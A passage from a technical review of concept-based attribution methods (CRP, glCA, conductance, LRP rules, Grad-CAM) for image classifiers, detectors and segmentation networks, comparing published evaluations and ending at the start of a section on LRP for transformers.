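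Relevance can show how the network uses a channel, which activations alone would not. Achtibat and colleagues found four channels in a VGG-16 network that all respond to buttons or keys. For a photograph of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance and the one for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For a laptop, the signs were almost reversed. The fourth channel was active for both images but had little or no relevance. Obtaining these negative values requires a rule in the upper pass that keeps negative contributions, which z+ does not.

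Some applications need only the upper pass. In *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026) explain a network that detects cars in drone images of floods. They add up each channel's relevance over all positions to get a list of concept scores for each detection, then cluster the lists from the training images. A new detection counts as an outlier if its list differs too much from the nearest cluster. In one case the network had mistaken a roof window for a white car, and the method flagged the detection because the concept "white vehicle side windows" scored unusually high. The pixel maps help a person understand the mistake, but the method doesn't need them to flag it.

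A concept can get a high relevance score by chance, so the score doesn't prove that the concept is connected to what the network predicts. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) addresses this problem for a network that predicts from a DNA sequence how accessible the DNA is in different cell types. The method computes each unit's CRP score for every cell type and subtracts the unit's average, which removes whatever the cell types have in common. For example, scores of 5 and 4 for two cell types become 0.5 and −0.5. A statistical test then checks whether a cluster of units carries information about the measured accessibility beyond what the rest of the layer carries. Only the units that pass get attribution maps.

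### Choosing example images by relevance

A channel has no name, so users have to work out what it stands for. The usual way is to look at the images that activate it most. Achtibat and colleagues propose choosing the images in which the channel has the highest relevance instead, which they call Relevance Maximization. The two selection criteria are

activation: Σ_i z_i(x)

relevance: Σ_i R_i(x | θ)

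where i runs over the positions of the channel. Both also exist in a version that uses the maximum over positions instead of the sum.

Suppose a channel has an activation of 5 in one image and 2 in another. If the layers above multiply these by 0.1 and 1, the relevance scores are 0.5 and 2. Choosing example images by activation would favor the first image, while choosing by relevance would favor the second, where the channel contributed more to the output. Relevance also depends on the class being explained, so one channel can have different example images for different classes.

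Achtibat and colleagues used this method to investigate why a VGG-16 network classified an image as a safe. The LRP map highlighted a watermark across the middle. The example images that most activated the channels responsible for this suggested that the channels detect white strokes, while the images in which the channels were most relevant suggested that they detect written characters. The researchers then searched for other images in which one of these channels was highly relevant, and found watermarks in several more classes, including "whistle", "mop" and "can opener". But the network also used the channel for a puma's whiskers and for spider webs, so deleting it could harm legitimate predictions. Switching off the most relevant channels in the watermark region showed that they helped the network recognise the safe but were not decisive.

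The choice of attribution method therefore affects both a concept's rank and what users think it means. The lower pass also affects how users interpret a concept, because CRP uses concept-conditional maps to mask out the irrelevant parts of the example images. Even with good examples, a channel may respond to several things or to something that has no name. *CE-FAM* (2025) argues that it is hard to tell what each concept represents with CRP and similar methods.

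### Testing for a concept chosen in advance

Motzkus and colleagues start from a named concept, such as "wheel", and look for it in the network. Their method, global-to-local Concept Attribution (glCA), has three steps:

1. Find a vector v in the activations of a layer that stands for the concept.
2. Run LRP from the output to that layer and project the relevance R on the vector: R_CAV = R · v.
3. Continue with LRP to the input.

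For the first step, Motzkus and colleagues compare several kinds of vector. A standard concept activation vector (CAV) consists of the weights of a linear classifier that separates the activations of images with the concept from those of images without it. Pattern-CAV uses the covariance between the activations and the concept labels, which makes it less sensitive to noise. Net2Vec learns a weight for each channel so that the weighted activations match hand-drawn masks of the concept. They average the first two kinds over all positions, so that every vector has one value per channel.

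The user can start the upper pass from all positive outputs of the object detector, from particular classes or from a single detection. For individual detections of people, the maps showed positive relevance on surfboards, skis and stop signs, which the network evidently used as context. glCA uses the α1β0 (z+) rule in the layers below its output stages, so negative areas in a concept map come from the projected relevance, not from the lower pass.

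The quality of the vector limits the quality of the map. Motzkus and colleagues found that their vectors for "wheel" represented mainly wheels of a certain size, orientation and context. A vector might capture the medium-sized wheel of a bicycle seen from the side but miss the small wheels of an office chair. A wheel may therefore be missing from the map because the vector is incomplete rather than because the network ignored the wheel.

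### Weighting or projection?

The formula R · v is ambiguous. Suppose that R = (2, 2) for the two hidden units of the worked network and that v = (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1. Read as an ordinary dot product, the formula gives the single number 2·0.6 + 2·0.8 = 2.8. But the lower pass needs a value for every channel, which leaves two readings:

- A weighting multiplies each channel's relevance by its entry in v. This gives (1.2, 1.6), with a total of 2.8.
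- A true projection multiplies the vector v by the dot product. This gives 2.8·(0.6, 0.8) = (1.68, 2.24), with a total of 3.92.

The two differ more when a channel has no relevance, because the projection can still assign it some. For R = (2, 0), the weighting gives (1.2, 0), but the projection gives (0.72, 0.96).

The weighting is more plausible, because Motzkus and colleagues compare the operation to a filter, and a filter should not create relevance in a channel that has none. If that channel were also inactive, LRP could not pass the new relevance on, because the channel's contributions would all be 0. Motzkus and colleagues do write that they "linearly" project the relevance, which favours the second reading. Their description of CRP as the special case in which v is 1 for one channel and 0 for the others fits both readings.

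Neither version conserves the original total of 4. Motzkus and colleagues acknowledge this and defend it by arguing that the projection removes information unrelated to the concept. CRP's mask also removes relevance, but what remains is a definite share of the output, and the shares of all channels add up to the whole. Relevance weighted by v can't be read as a share in this way, because doubling v doubles the concept's score and a negative entry reverses the sign of a channel's relevance. With v = (0.8, −0.6), for example, the result is (1.6, −1.2), although both channels raised the output.

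The defence is therefore reasonable when the map is used to show where the concept appears, because the length of v doesn't affect the map's pattern. It is weaker when the map is used to measure how strongly the network used the concept. Motzkus and colleagues also sort images by this strength, which they measure as the ratio of projected to total relevance. The sorting works for a single vector, but a comparison between "wheel" and "eye" would depend on the lengths of their vectors.

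### Directions that conserve relevance

Chormai and colleagues found a way to use directions without losing conservation. They insert a virtual layer that rotates the activations into a new set of perpendicular directions and then back again, so the network's output stays the same. Each concept is one of these directions or a group of them. For a single direction u of length 1, the concept's relevance is

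R_u = (u · a) · (u · c)

where a is the list of activations and c is each unit's relevance divided by its activation. In the worked network, a = (2, 1) and c = (1, 2). The direction (0.6, 0.8) then has a relevance of 2·2.2 = 4.4, and the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) has 1·(−0.4) = −0.4. Together they make 4, the full output. Weighting by the same two vectors gives 2.8 and 0.4, which add up to only 3.2.

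The method learns the directions from data instead of taking them from labelled images. One version, principal relevant component analysis, finds the directions with the highest average relevance. Another, disentangled relevant subspace analysis, divides the layer into several groups of directions, each highly relevant in some of the images. For the class "basketball" in VGG-16, four such groups corresponded to the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball. As with CRP, a person has to name the groups.

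Both versions use c, which comes from the upper pass, so a different attribution method can change which concepts the analysis finds. In CRP, it changes only the channels' scores.

### Concept-guided counterfactual images

A counterfactual image is an altered version of a photograph that leads the network to output a different class. *CoLa-DCE* (Motzkus, Hellert and Schmid, 2024) restricts the alterations to a few concepts. It compares the photograph with reference images by their activations or LRP relevance in one layer. The target class is the one predicted for the nearest reference image whose prediction differs from the photograph's. The method then computes the gradient of the target class, sums it over the positions in each channel, and keeps the channels with the largest absolute sums. It passes the gradient of these channels back to the input to guide a diffusion model, which generates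 images by gradually removing noise.

The gradient suits this task better than LRP because the program has to find changes that would raise the score. In the worked network, the gradient through h2 is (−2, 4, 2), so lowering x1 would help. The z+ map through h2 would miss this because it gives x1 a score of 0. One weakness of the method is that the program lifts the restriction to the chosen concepts for the last 50 generation steps. Motzkus, Hellert and Schmid report no visible change in meaning from these steps, but the steps make the network more likely to output the target class, so the chosen concepts may not account for the whole effect.

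### Which methods could replace LRP?

Any method that works backwards layer by layer can stop at the concept layer, apply a mask and continue. Gradient × input is the easiest substitute for LRP. In a ReLU network, a concept's score is its activation times the derivative of the output with respect to it, and its map keeps only the chain-rule terms that pass through the concept. The concept maps add up exactly to the ordinary map, and they are the same as CRP's under the basic LRP rule. DeepLIFT can apply the same mask to its multipliers. Guided backpropagation can also use the mask, but its scores don't measure how much a concept contributes to the output.

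Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, divided integrated gradients in a similar way. They call the part that flows through a hidden unit its conductance:

C_ik = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ (∂f_c/∂a_k) · (∂a_k/∂x_i) dα

This is the integrated gradients formula with the derivative restricted to the part that passes through unit k, whose activation is a_k. The sum of C_ik over the pixels is the unit's importance, and the importance scores of all units in a layer add up to the output for the image minus the output for the baseline. For each pixel, the scores through all the layer's units add up to its ordinary integrated gradient, as *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) also notes.

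Conductance and gradient × input differ when h2 has a bias of −0.5. With a zero baseline, the conductance is (2, 1, −1) through h1 and (−2, 2, 1) through h2, which gives concept scores of 2 and 1. These concept maps show that x1 and x3 each raised one concept and lowered the other. The effects cancel in the full map, (0, 3, 0), which wrongly suggests that x1 and x3 had no influence. Gradient × input also gives concept scores of 2 and 1, but its map through h2 is (−4, 4, 2), which adds up to 2 rather than 1 because the bias's contribution isn't assigned to any pixel.

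The main drawback of conductance is the amount of computation it needs. With 50 steps between the baseline and the image, maps for ten concepts need 50 upper passes and 500 lower passes, while CRP needs one upper pass and ten lower passes. Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one of their experiments to 100 images because the computation did not scale well. The importance scores alone need less computation, because a program can estimate them from the gradient at the concept layer and the change in each activation from one step to the next.

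Chormai and colleagues also describe applying integrated gradients once in each pass. Doing this exactly requires one integral inside another, so they treat the concept's relevance as a linear function of its activations. The relevance scores still sum to the correct total if both parts of the network output zero for a zero input, but the concept maps no longer add up to the ordinary integrated gradients map at each pixel.

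### Why Grad-CAM and methods that alter the input fit badly

Grad-CAM propagates back from the output to a chosen layer but does not continue to the input. It can score the channels in that layer, and Heydari and colleagues test it among other methods for doing so. But its map of a single concept is the channel's coarse activation grid multiplied by one weight, so it also marks places where the layers above did not use the activation.

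Some recent methods leave this limitation in place. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) computes a map of where a concept appears and a separate number for how much the concept matters to a class. *ConEx* (2026) locates a concept by adding up the layer's channels, weighted by how strongly each is associated with the concept. The resulting maps are the same for every class because they show where the network detected the concept. A concept-conditional map, by contrast, is meant to show which pixels contributed to the output through the concept.

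Methods that alter the input don't produce scores for hidden units. LIME, for example, uses only the network's outputs, fitting a simple model to those for many altered images. A program could switch off channels instead of pixels to measure how much each concept contributes to the output. In the worked network, switching off either hidden unit lowers the output by 2, which agrees with LRP. But to locate the concept in the image, the program would have to repeat these measurements for every altered image. If scoring the concepts takes 100 runs and locating them takes 1,000 altered images, the full explanation takes 100,000 runs.

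Chormai and colleagues avoid these nested calculations for Shapley values by using the same linear approximation as for integrated gradients, and the concept maps again do not add up to the ordinary map. The computation was still so slow that they evaluated the Shapley-based concept explanations on only ten images per class.

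## How does the attribution method change the concept explanation?

In a concept explanation, the upper pass scores the concepts and the lower pass locates them in the image. Researchers have compared several attribution methods in the upper pass, but they nearly always use LRP in the lower one. There is therefore much better evidence on how the attribution method affects which concepts are included in an explanation than on how it affects their locations.

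### Scoring typical combinations of concepts

*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) introduced the clustering of concept-score lists, which Heydari and colleagues later applied to drone images. The centre of each cluster is a prototype, a combination of concepts that the network typically uses for a class. For polar bears, separate prototypes represent bears on ice and bears in water.

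To find out which attribution method gives the best prototypes, Dreyer and colleagues tested three image classifiers (VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0) with five measures:

- Faithfulness is the effect on the class score of switching off channels in the order given by the nearest prototype.
- Stability is the similarity between prototypes from different parts of the training data.
- Sparseness is the difference between a prototype and one that weights all concepts equally.
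- Coverage is the percentage of new images that the clusters assign to the right one of eight related species, such as eight kinds of cat. Guessing would give 12.5%.
- Outlier detection measures how well the clusters separate those eight species from five others of the same family. Guessing would give 50.

The table gives averages over the tested layers of each network. Higher is better for all five measures. The composite uses the ε rule in the dense layers and the z+ rule in the convolutional layers.

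| Measure and network | LRP, ε rule | Gradient × input | LRP composite | Guided backpropagation | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, VGG | 12.2 | 12.2 | 12.6 | 12.0 | 11.1 |
| Faithfulness, ResNet | 14.2 | 14.2 | 13.6 | 13.0 | 13.1 |
| Faithfulness, EfficientNet | 7.4 | 6.7 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Stability, VGG | 91.7 | 91.8 | 98.1 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| Stability, ResNet | 90.6 | 90.7 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 98.8 |
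| Stability, EfficientNet | 96.1 | 84.1 | 99.0 | 85.9 | 92.8 |
| Sparseness, VGG | 37.1 | 37.1 | 21.0 | 31.1 | 11.4 |
| Sparseness, ResNet | 36.6 | 36.6 | 22.8 | 30.9 | 12.2 |
| Sparseness, EfficientNet | 37.0 | 35.5 | 14.0 | 31.8 | 24.0 |
| Coverage, VGG | 56.4 | 56.2 | 42.3 | 43.6 | 24.8 |
| Coverage, ResNet | 66.5 | 66.3 | 56.5 | 59.3 | 41.6 |
| Coverage, EfficientNet | 71.3 | 50.8 | 50.2 | 53.2 | 36.1 |
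| Outlier detection, VGG | 70.9 | 70.4 | 65.6 | 66.2 | 55.8 |
| Outlier detection, ResNet | 78.8 | 78.3 | 73.3 | 74.8 | 60.8 |
| Outlier detection, EfficientNet | 82.8 | 72.9 | 68.2 | 73.5 | 60.2 |

On VGG and ResNet, the ε rule and gradient × input never differ by more than 0.5. This is expected from their equality for ReLU networks when ε is small, so LRP has no advantage here over gradient × input, which is easier to run.

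The two versions of LRP differ far more from each other. To see how much they differ in sparseness, suppose that k of n concepts share a prototype's total equally and the rest get nothing. The cosine similarity between this prototype and one spread evenly over all n concepts is then √(k/n). If the table's score is 100 times one minus this cosine, 37.1 corresponds to an even spread over 40% of the concepts, and the composite's 21.0 to 62%.

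Part of this difference may come from averaging. A prototype is a mean over many images, so a concept that scores 0.2 in half of them and −0.2 in the other half gets a prototype score of about 0 and looks irrelevant, although it mattered in every image. The ε rule keeps more negative scores than the composite, so more of its scores can cancel. Its prototypes may therefore be sparser than the explanations of single images.

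The composite's high stability is also only weak evidence in its favor, because a method that gave every image the same scores would be perfectly stable. The composite is worse at telling related species apart, with coverage 14 points below that of the ε rule on VGG and 10 points below on ResNet. Sixt and colleagues' result on the z+ rule may explain this. If repeated use of the rule makes the relevance of different classes converge, the concept scores for a lynx and a leopard will also become more alike.

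All the relevance methods beat activations on coverage, but the comparison slightly favours the relevance methods. Their backward pass starts from the score of one class, so their concept scores already depend on that class's weights, whereas activations are computed without those weights. The faithfulness test is less open to this objection, and the relevance methods' lead over activations is smaller on that test.

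### Why the methods differ on EfficientNet

On EfficientNet, the ε rule has a coverage of 71.3 and gradient × input only 50.8. Both standard errors are 0.3, so the difference is too large to be due to chance. The most likely reason is that EfficientNet lacks the properties that make the two methods equal.

EfficientNet uses the SiLU activation function, z·sigmoid(z), instead of ReLU. LRP's factor f(z)/z is therefore sigmoid(z), which is always positive. Gradient × input uses the derivative, which is negative for z below about −1.28. At z = −2, for example, the LRP factor is 0.12 and the derivative is −0.09. The two methods can therefore differ on whether a concept counted for or against the class.

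EfficientNet also contains gates, which multiply each channel by a number between 0 and 1 computed from the channels' averages over the image. Gradient × input passes attribution back through both the channel and its gate, while LRP usually passes all of it through the channel, as Heydari and colleagues do for similar gates in a segmentation network. If an LRP program treats EfficientNet's gates this way, it removes another source of variation that remains in gradient × input.

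The stability scores fit this explanation. On EfficientNet, the two methods that use derivatives of the activation function, gradient × input and guided backpropagation, score 84.1 and 85.9, while the two versions of LRP score 96.1 and 99.0. But stability alone does not produce good coverage, since the composite is the most stable of the four and has the lowest coverage. The ε rule seems to do well because it avoids the unstable derivatives and keeps negative evidence.

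A simple test would be to replace only the derivative of SiLU with f(z)/z in gradient × input and leave the gates alone. This would show how much of the gap comes from the activation function. Until someone runs that test, the result supports using LRP-ε on networks like EfficientNet but doesn't show which part of LRP causes the gap.

### When the choice of method makes no difference

Most of the methods give identical concept scores at a layer that feeds directly into a linear output. If a_k is the activation of concept k, w_k its weight and b the bias, the class score is

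f_c = Σ_k w_k·a_k + b

The derivative of the class score with respect to a_k is the weight w_k, so gradient × activation gives w_k·a_k. LRP's basic rule divides each contribution by the class score and multiplies it by the relevance, which is also the class score, so the result is again w_k·a_k. Integrated gradients along a path from zero activations averages a constant derivative, and DeepLIFT's multiplier is also w_k. Switching the concept off lowers the output by exactly w_k·a_k, whichever other concepts are already off, so its Shapley value is also w_k·a_k.

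If three concepts have activations of 2, 1 and 3 and weights of 1, −1 and 0.5, and there is no bias, the output is 2 − 1 + 1.5 = 2.5.

| Method | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Concept 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic LRP, gradient × activation, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, switching off | 2 | −1 | 1.5 |
| LRP, z+ rule | 1.43 | 0 | 1.07 |
| Gradient alone | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Activation alone | 2 | 1 | 3 |

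The ε rule multiplies all the scores in the top row by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. The z+ rule changes the explanation because it hides the concept that counted against the class.

ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 both average each channel of their last convolutional features over the image and then apply one linear layer. The argument still holds because averaging only divides a channel's relevance among that channel's positions. Grad-CAM also gives the same concept scores. With Z positions, the gradient at each is w_k/Z, and multiplying this by the channel's summed activation gives w_k times its average activation. Even the LRP composite gives the same scores, since it uses the ε rule in the linear layer.

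Dreyer and colleagues averaged EfficientNet's coverage over nine layers. The last layer contributes nothing to the 20.5-point gap, so the gap must come from the eight earlier layers, where it averages about 23 points. VGG-16 has three dense layers above its last convolution, with ReLUs between them, so the equivalence does not extend to its convolutional concepts.

Most of the debate about how to score concepts therefore doesn't matter when explaining a ResNet through its last convolutional layer, as long as the explanation starts from the class score rather than the softmax probability. Attribution methods can still produce different maps of those concepts when they propagate from that layer back to the pixels.

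### Segmentation and object detection

The choice of attribution method matters more in networks that label pixels or find objects, because these networks have more layers above the concepts. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, a 2023 workshop paper by Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, compares six ways of scoring concepts in such networks. They include the segmentation networks UNet and DeepLabV3+, which assign each pixel to a class, and the object detectors YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, which draw boxes around objects.

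For each of 100 random predictions, the researchers switched off channels from highest score to lowest and recorded how far the output fell. They also started with all channels off and restored the highest-scoring ones first. The table gives the areas between the resulting curves and the starting level, averaged over layers. Higher values are better for both removal and insertion. The last four rows give the percentage of concepts needed for 80% of the total attribution, where lower means sparser.

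| Measure and network | LRP, z+ | LRP, γ | LRP, ε | Grad-CAM | Gradient | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal, UNet | 4.24 | 4.51 | 4.54 | 4.41 | 4.45 | 2.83 |
| Removal, DeepLabV3+ | 2.52 | 2.78 | 3.25 | 3.79 | 3.66 | 2.10 |
| Removal, YOLOv5 | 1.89 | 2.07 | 2.43 | 1.81 | 1.81 | 1.49 |
| Removal, YOLOv6 | 1.23 | 1.34 | 1.42 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 0.82 |
| Insertion, UNet | 4.64 | 5.16 | 5.38 | 5.27 | 5.25 | 3.49 |
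| Insertion, DeepLabV3+ | 2.62 | 2.75 | 3.29 | 3.91 | 3.77 | 2.36 |
| Insertion, YOLOv5 | 2.49 | 2.63 | 2.79 | 2.37 | 2.36 | 2.17 |
| Insertion, YOLOv6 | 1.66 | 1.72 | 1.42 | 1.25 | 1.23 | 1.14 |
| Concepts for 80%, UNet | 26.9 | 22.2 | 26.5 | 27.1 | 33.2 | 61.4 |
| Concepts for 80%, DeepLabV3+ | 42.8 | 34.0 | 37.8 | 28.3 | 42.7 | 63.2 |
| Concepts for 80%, YOLOv5 | 52.4 | 41.0 | 34.9 | 25.0 | 36.7 | 68.3 |
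| Concepts for 80%, YOLOv6 | 22.4 | 18.1 | 23.1 | 13.8 | 28.4 | 45.9 |

LRP-ε does best in the removal test on three of the four networks, though its lead on UNet is tiny. On the fourth, DeepLabV3+, Grad-CAM and the plain gradient are clearly more faithful than any version of LRP. Grad-CAM also needs the fewest concepts on every network except UNet, where LRP-γ does.

A sparse list of concepts isn't necessarily a faithful one. On the two YOLO networks, Grad-CAM needs the fewest concepts but is less faithful than every LRP rule, because switching off the concepts it ranks highest affects the output less. But on DeepLabV3+, Grad-CAM is both the sparsest and the most faithful method.

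Even the sparsest explanations are long. In a layer with 512 channels, YOLOv6's average of 13.8% for Grad-CAM would mean about 71 concepts, compared with 93 for LRP-γ and 235 for activations. A person would probably look at the top five or ten, and the 80% share gives little information about those.

Dreyer and colleagues consider LRP-γ a good compromise between faithfulness and complexity. They base this partly on another measure, the standard deviation of a concept's scores across images of the same class, and treat a low value as a sign of little noise. On DeepLabV3+, the standard deviation is 0.28 for LRP-γ and 0.60 for Grad-CAM. But activations have the lowest values on all four networks and are the least faithful, so a low value may only mean that a method ignores real differences between images. Without this measure, Grad-CAM would be the better choice on DeepLabV3+.

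The removal test should also favour methods close to gradient × activation while few channels are off, because gradient × activation is a linear estimate of the effect of setting a channel to zero. Dreyer and colleagues found that LRP-γ and z+ often catch up or overtake after more removals. They suggest that these rules filter out noise and so capture features that matter more generally. However, a network with most of its channels off is in an unfamiliar state, and its behaviour there may reveal little about the original prediction.

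### Results that changed between versions

These rankings depend on which methods are compared. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) first published the study as a preprint without Grad-CAM. In that version, LRP-γ needed the fewest concepts on three networks, and the gradient was the most faithful method on DeepLabV3+. Both results changed when the later version added Grad-CAM.

On UNet, even the order of the original methods changed. LRP-ε had the lowest removal score of the relevance methods in the preprint, at 4.32, but the highest in the workshop version, at 4.54. LRP-γ fell from 4.90 to 4.51. One known difference is that the preprint started the backward pass with a relevance of 1 at every explained pixel, while the workshop version started it with the pixel's class score.

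That can't be the whole reason, because the best removal score for activations on UNet also fell, from 3.03 to 2.83, and activations don't depend on the starting relevance. Something else must have changed, perhaps the sample of predictions. The published UNet scores for LRP-ε, LRP-γ, the gradient and Grad-CAM are too close to justify a ranking, since they lie within 0.13 of each other, which is less than the change between versions.

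The advantage over activations is more robust. In March 2026, Heydari and colleagues repeated the removal and insertion tests on networks trained on flood images. They used the last four convolutional layers of PIDNet, a segmentation network, and every eighth convolutional layer of a larger YOLOv6 model. LRP-ε, the gradient and Grad-CAM again did best, while activations were only slightly better than a random order. In a picture with several objects, a strong activation may have nothing to do with the object being explained.

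LRP-ε also beat the other LRP rules in this test, but Heydari and colleagues recommend z+ for convolutional networks in general because it does better in localisation tests. A user can follow both results by using ε in the pass that ranks the concepts and z+ in the pass that draws the maps. CRP allows this, but a user who mixes rules should say so, because the map then no longer divides up the relevance that produced the ranking.

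### How much of a concept lies in the background?

For the lower pass, a test of background use by Dreyer and colleagues comes closest to a comparison. They define a concept's context score as the share of its positive attribution that falls outside the object. If a concept's positive attribution totals 6 inside the object's box and 2 outside, the score is 2/8 = 0.25.

To check these scores, they altered the backgrounds with noise, grey or random colours and measured how much each concept's relevance changed. If the relevance falls from 4 to 3, for example, the background sensitivity is 1/4 = 0.25. A good map should give high context scores to the concepts that are sensitive to the background. The table compares the context scores with the background sensitivities and gives the typical error as a range over the four networks.

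| Source of the map | Resolution | Correlation | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-conditional LRP | Pixels | 0.69 | 15.7–19.8 |
| LRP, stopped at the concept layer | Grid of the layer | 0.67 | 16.9–21.9 |
| Activation | Grid of the layer | 0.65 | 35.5–47.6 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Pixels | 0.43 | 19.3–27.2 |
| Grad-CAM with a separate gradient at each position | Grid of the layer | 0.40 | 19.9–28.9 |
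| Grad-CAM | Grid of the layer | 0.25 | 23.1–27.8 |

LRP ranks first, but it gains most of its advantage before it propagates relevance from the concept layer to the pixels. That last step raises the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.69. It lowers the typical error by 6.2 points on YOLOv5 but by less than 2 points on each of the other networks. A coarse relevance map is therefore nearly as good as a pixel-level one for measuring background use.

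Activations have a high correlation but large errors because they overestimate the background. For example, one YOLOv6 channel responds to the spotted skin of giraffes. When the network detects one giraffe in a group, the channel is active on all of them, and the other giraffes count as background. Relevance is more specific to the detection being explained.

The test is biased towards LRP. Background sensitivity is measured as a change in concept relevance, and the concepts and images for the test were chosen using LRP. A method that gave a concept a different importance than LRP did could score lower even if it were right. A fairer standard would be the change in the network's output when the background changes, with and without the concept switched off.

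Some of the study's other experiments come closer to this. The concept scores suggested that YOLOv6 uses features of dogs to detect frisbees. When the researchers removed the dog from a photograph, the network no longer detected the frisbee. Switching off the dog concepts lowered the frisbee's score by about 6% in images with a dog but had no significant effect in images without one. Surfboard detections also depended more on concepts for people than detections of people did on concepts for surfboards. This fits the training data, in which 97% of the images with a surfboard also showed a person, while only 5% of those with a person showed a surfboard. These experiments confirm that the network uses the concepts, although another attribution method might have found them too.

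### Tests of maps for named concepts

Motzkus and colleagues tested their concept maps on two object detectors, SSD and Faster R-CNN, using photographs in which annotators had outlined parts such as eyes and wheels. Their localisation score is the share of a map's positive attribution that falls inside the concept's outline. They compared different vectors for the concept and used LRP throughout.

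Net2Vec had the best localisation for most concepts at its best layer, which is unsurprising because it learns from the same kind of outline that the test uses. Pattern-CAV scored much lower in most layers but did best for "plant". Its maps tended to include other parts of the object and any background that often appears with the concept.

In the removal test, Motzkus and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring pixels and measured how far the detection's class score fell. All the maps did much better than a random order, and Pattern-CAV did particularly well despite its poor localisation. They suggest that its maps mark generally useful features of the object as well as the concept. A strong fall in the class score is therefore weak evidence that a map shows the right concept.

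Another test measured how the concept's share of the total relevance changed as pixels were removed. The share fell quickly, which suggests that the maps find the pixels behind the concept score. But LRP and the same concept vector produced both the map and the share, so the test mainly shows that the method is consistent with itself. Removing pixels in random order is also an easy baseline to beat. An ordinary LRP map of the whole object, or a concept map from gradient × input, would have been a harder one.

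None of these studies replaces LRP with another method in the lower pass while keeping the concept scores fixed. The background test with Guided Grad-CAM comes closest, but Guided Grad-CAM also changes how the concept is weighted at the layer above. The claim that LRP makes concept maps sparser or more exact than another method would therefore rest on evidence from ordinary attribution maps.

Maps of two concepts start from different patterns at the same layer, and the convergence that Sixt and colleagues found under z+ could affect them too. If both concepts are relevant at the same positions, z+ may give them nearly identical details, even if one stands for fur and the other for an ear. The maps would differ mainly when the concepts are relevant at different positions. Users can check this by comparing the normalised maps of two overlapping concepts.

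The settings in the detection study also favour smooth maps. In most cases, Dreyer and colleagues used the flat rule in the first convolutional layer and z+ in the others. They chose the flat rule to smooth the map and locate concepts more robustly. That is reasonable for showing a wheel or a patch of fur, but the maps are not exact to the pixel.

### Using concept scores to find misleading features

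A concept explanation may also be useful without anyone looking at the maps. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) used relevance scores from CRP to find images on which a network relied on a misleading feature. They trained ResNet-18 networks on nine versions of five datasets. In one of these, a faint or bold watermark usually indicated whether a face was smiling. They clustered the relevance scores to separate the typical images from the few in which the watermark did not match the expression.

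This worked for only five of the nine versions. It worked almost perfectly when the misleading feature was the brightness of a plain background, but not when it was a person's gender. For the watermark, the method assigned 30 non-smiling faces to the group with a bold watermark, but only six (20%) belonged there. In most datasets, the rare groups contained just ten images each, so the method had few examples to work with.

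Correcting a network with the wrong groups can lower its accuracy. On a dataset of ovarian follicles, one correction method raised the network's average accuracy across groups from 72.5% to 79.8% when it used the true groups, but lowered it to 68.8% when it used the groups from the clustering.

Delzer and Bender tried several LRP settings but did not compare LRP with other attribution methods. They found no direct link between how good the maps looked and how well the clustering worked. Clear maps of faces led to poor clusters, and less attractive maps of simple squares led to very good ones. The choice of layer had the largest effect of any setting. They conclude that the scores need to be consistent within a group and different between groups.

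The coverage measure in the prototype study tests a similar property, and LRP-ε beat the composite on it for all three networks. People usually prefer the composite for its cleaner maps, but a user who wants to cluster predictions may need a different rule.

### A user study of concept maps

Achtibat and colleagues reported a user study in 2022 with 25 people for each type of explanation. Participants who saw concept maps correctly identified 89.1% of the positive cases, compared with 74.9% for Grad-CAM and 53.7% for integrated gradients.

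These results suggest that splitting an explanation into concepts helps people, but they can't show how much LRP contributed. The Grad-CAM and integrated gradients groups saw a different kind of explanation as well as a different attribution method, and either difference could account for the better result. True positives also cover only half of the task, since a person who always answered "yes" would score 100%.

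To separate the two effects, a study would need a group that saw the same concepts and example images, but with concept maps made by another method, such as gradient × input. The study would have to use LRP with a composite of rules, because on a ReLU network the basic rule gives the same maps as gradient × input.

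## Does the case for LRP carry over to transformers?

Most of the evidence on LRP comes from convolutional networks, but transformers now dominate image and language models. A transformer works on a list of tokens, each represented as a vector. In a language model, a token is a word or part of one. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a token. ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer from 2020, divides a 224 × 224-pixel image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. It also adds a "class token" and computes the class scores from that token's final vector.

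Each transformer block first applies attention, which moves information between tokens. Attention computes a similarity score for every pair of tokens, using a "query" vector from one and a "key" vector from the other. Softmax turns each token's scores into weights that add up to 1, and the token receives the weighted sum of all tokens' "value" vectors. A small ordinary network then processes each token separately. Skip connections bypass both parts, and layer normalisation subtracts each token's mean and divides by its standard deviation.

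### Why the older rules fail

The basic LRP rule divides relevance among inputs that the network multiplies by fixed weights, but attention multiplies two sets of activations. Suppose attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25 multiply two values, 4 and 8, so the result is 3 + 2 = 5. Applying the rule with the values held fixed assigns relevance of 3 and 2 to the attention weights. Applying it again with the attention weights held fixed assigns another 3 and 2 to the values. Total relevance has doubled from 5 to 10, and it would double again at the next such product.

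Layer normalisation causes the opposite problem. Doubling all the numbers in a token leaves the normalised result almost unchanged, so the contributions from gradient × input sum to nearly zero. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) note that a linear approximation of this layer has a constant term that absorbs over 99% of the relevance.

Softmax also has a constant part, because it produces equal positive weights even when all its inputs are 0. Some earlier versions of LRP shared the relevance of this constant among the inputs, or passed relevance through softmax unchanged. An input of 0 could then receive relevance, which the rule for the layer below would divide by a number close to 0. In an example with LLaMa 2, this produced scores as large as 10^15, whereas AttnLRP's scores stayed between −4 and 4.

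### AttnLRP rule by rule

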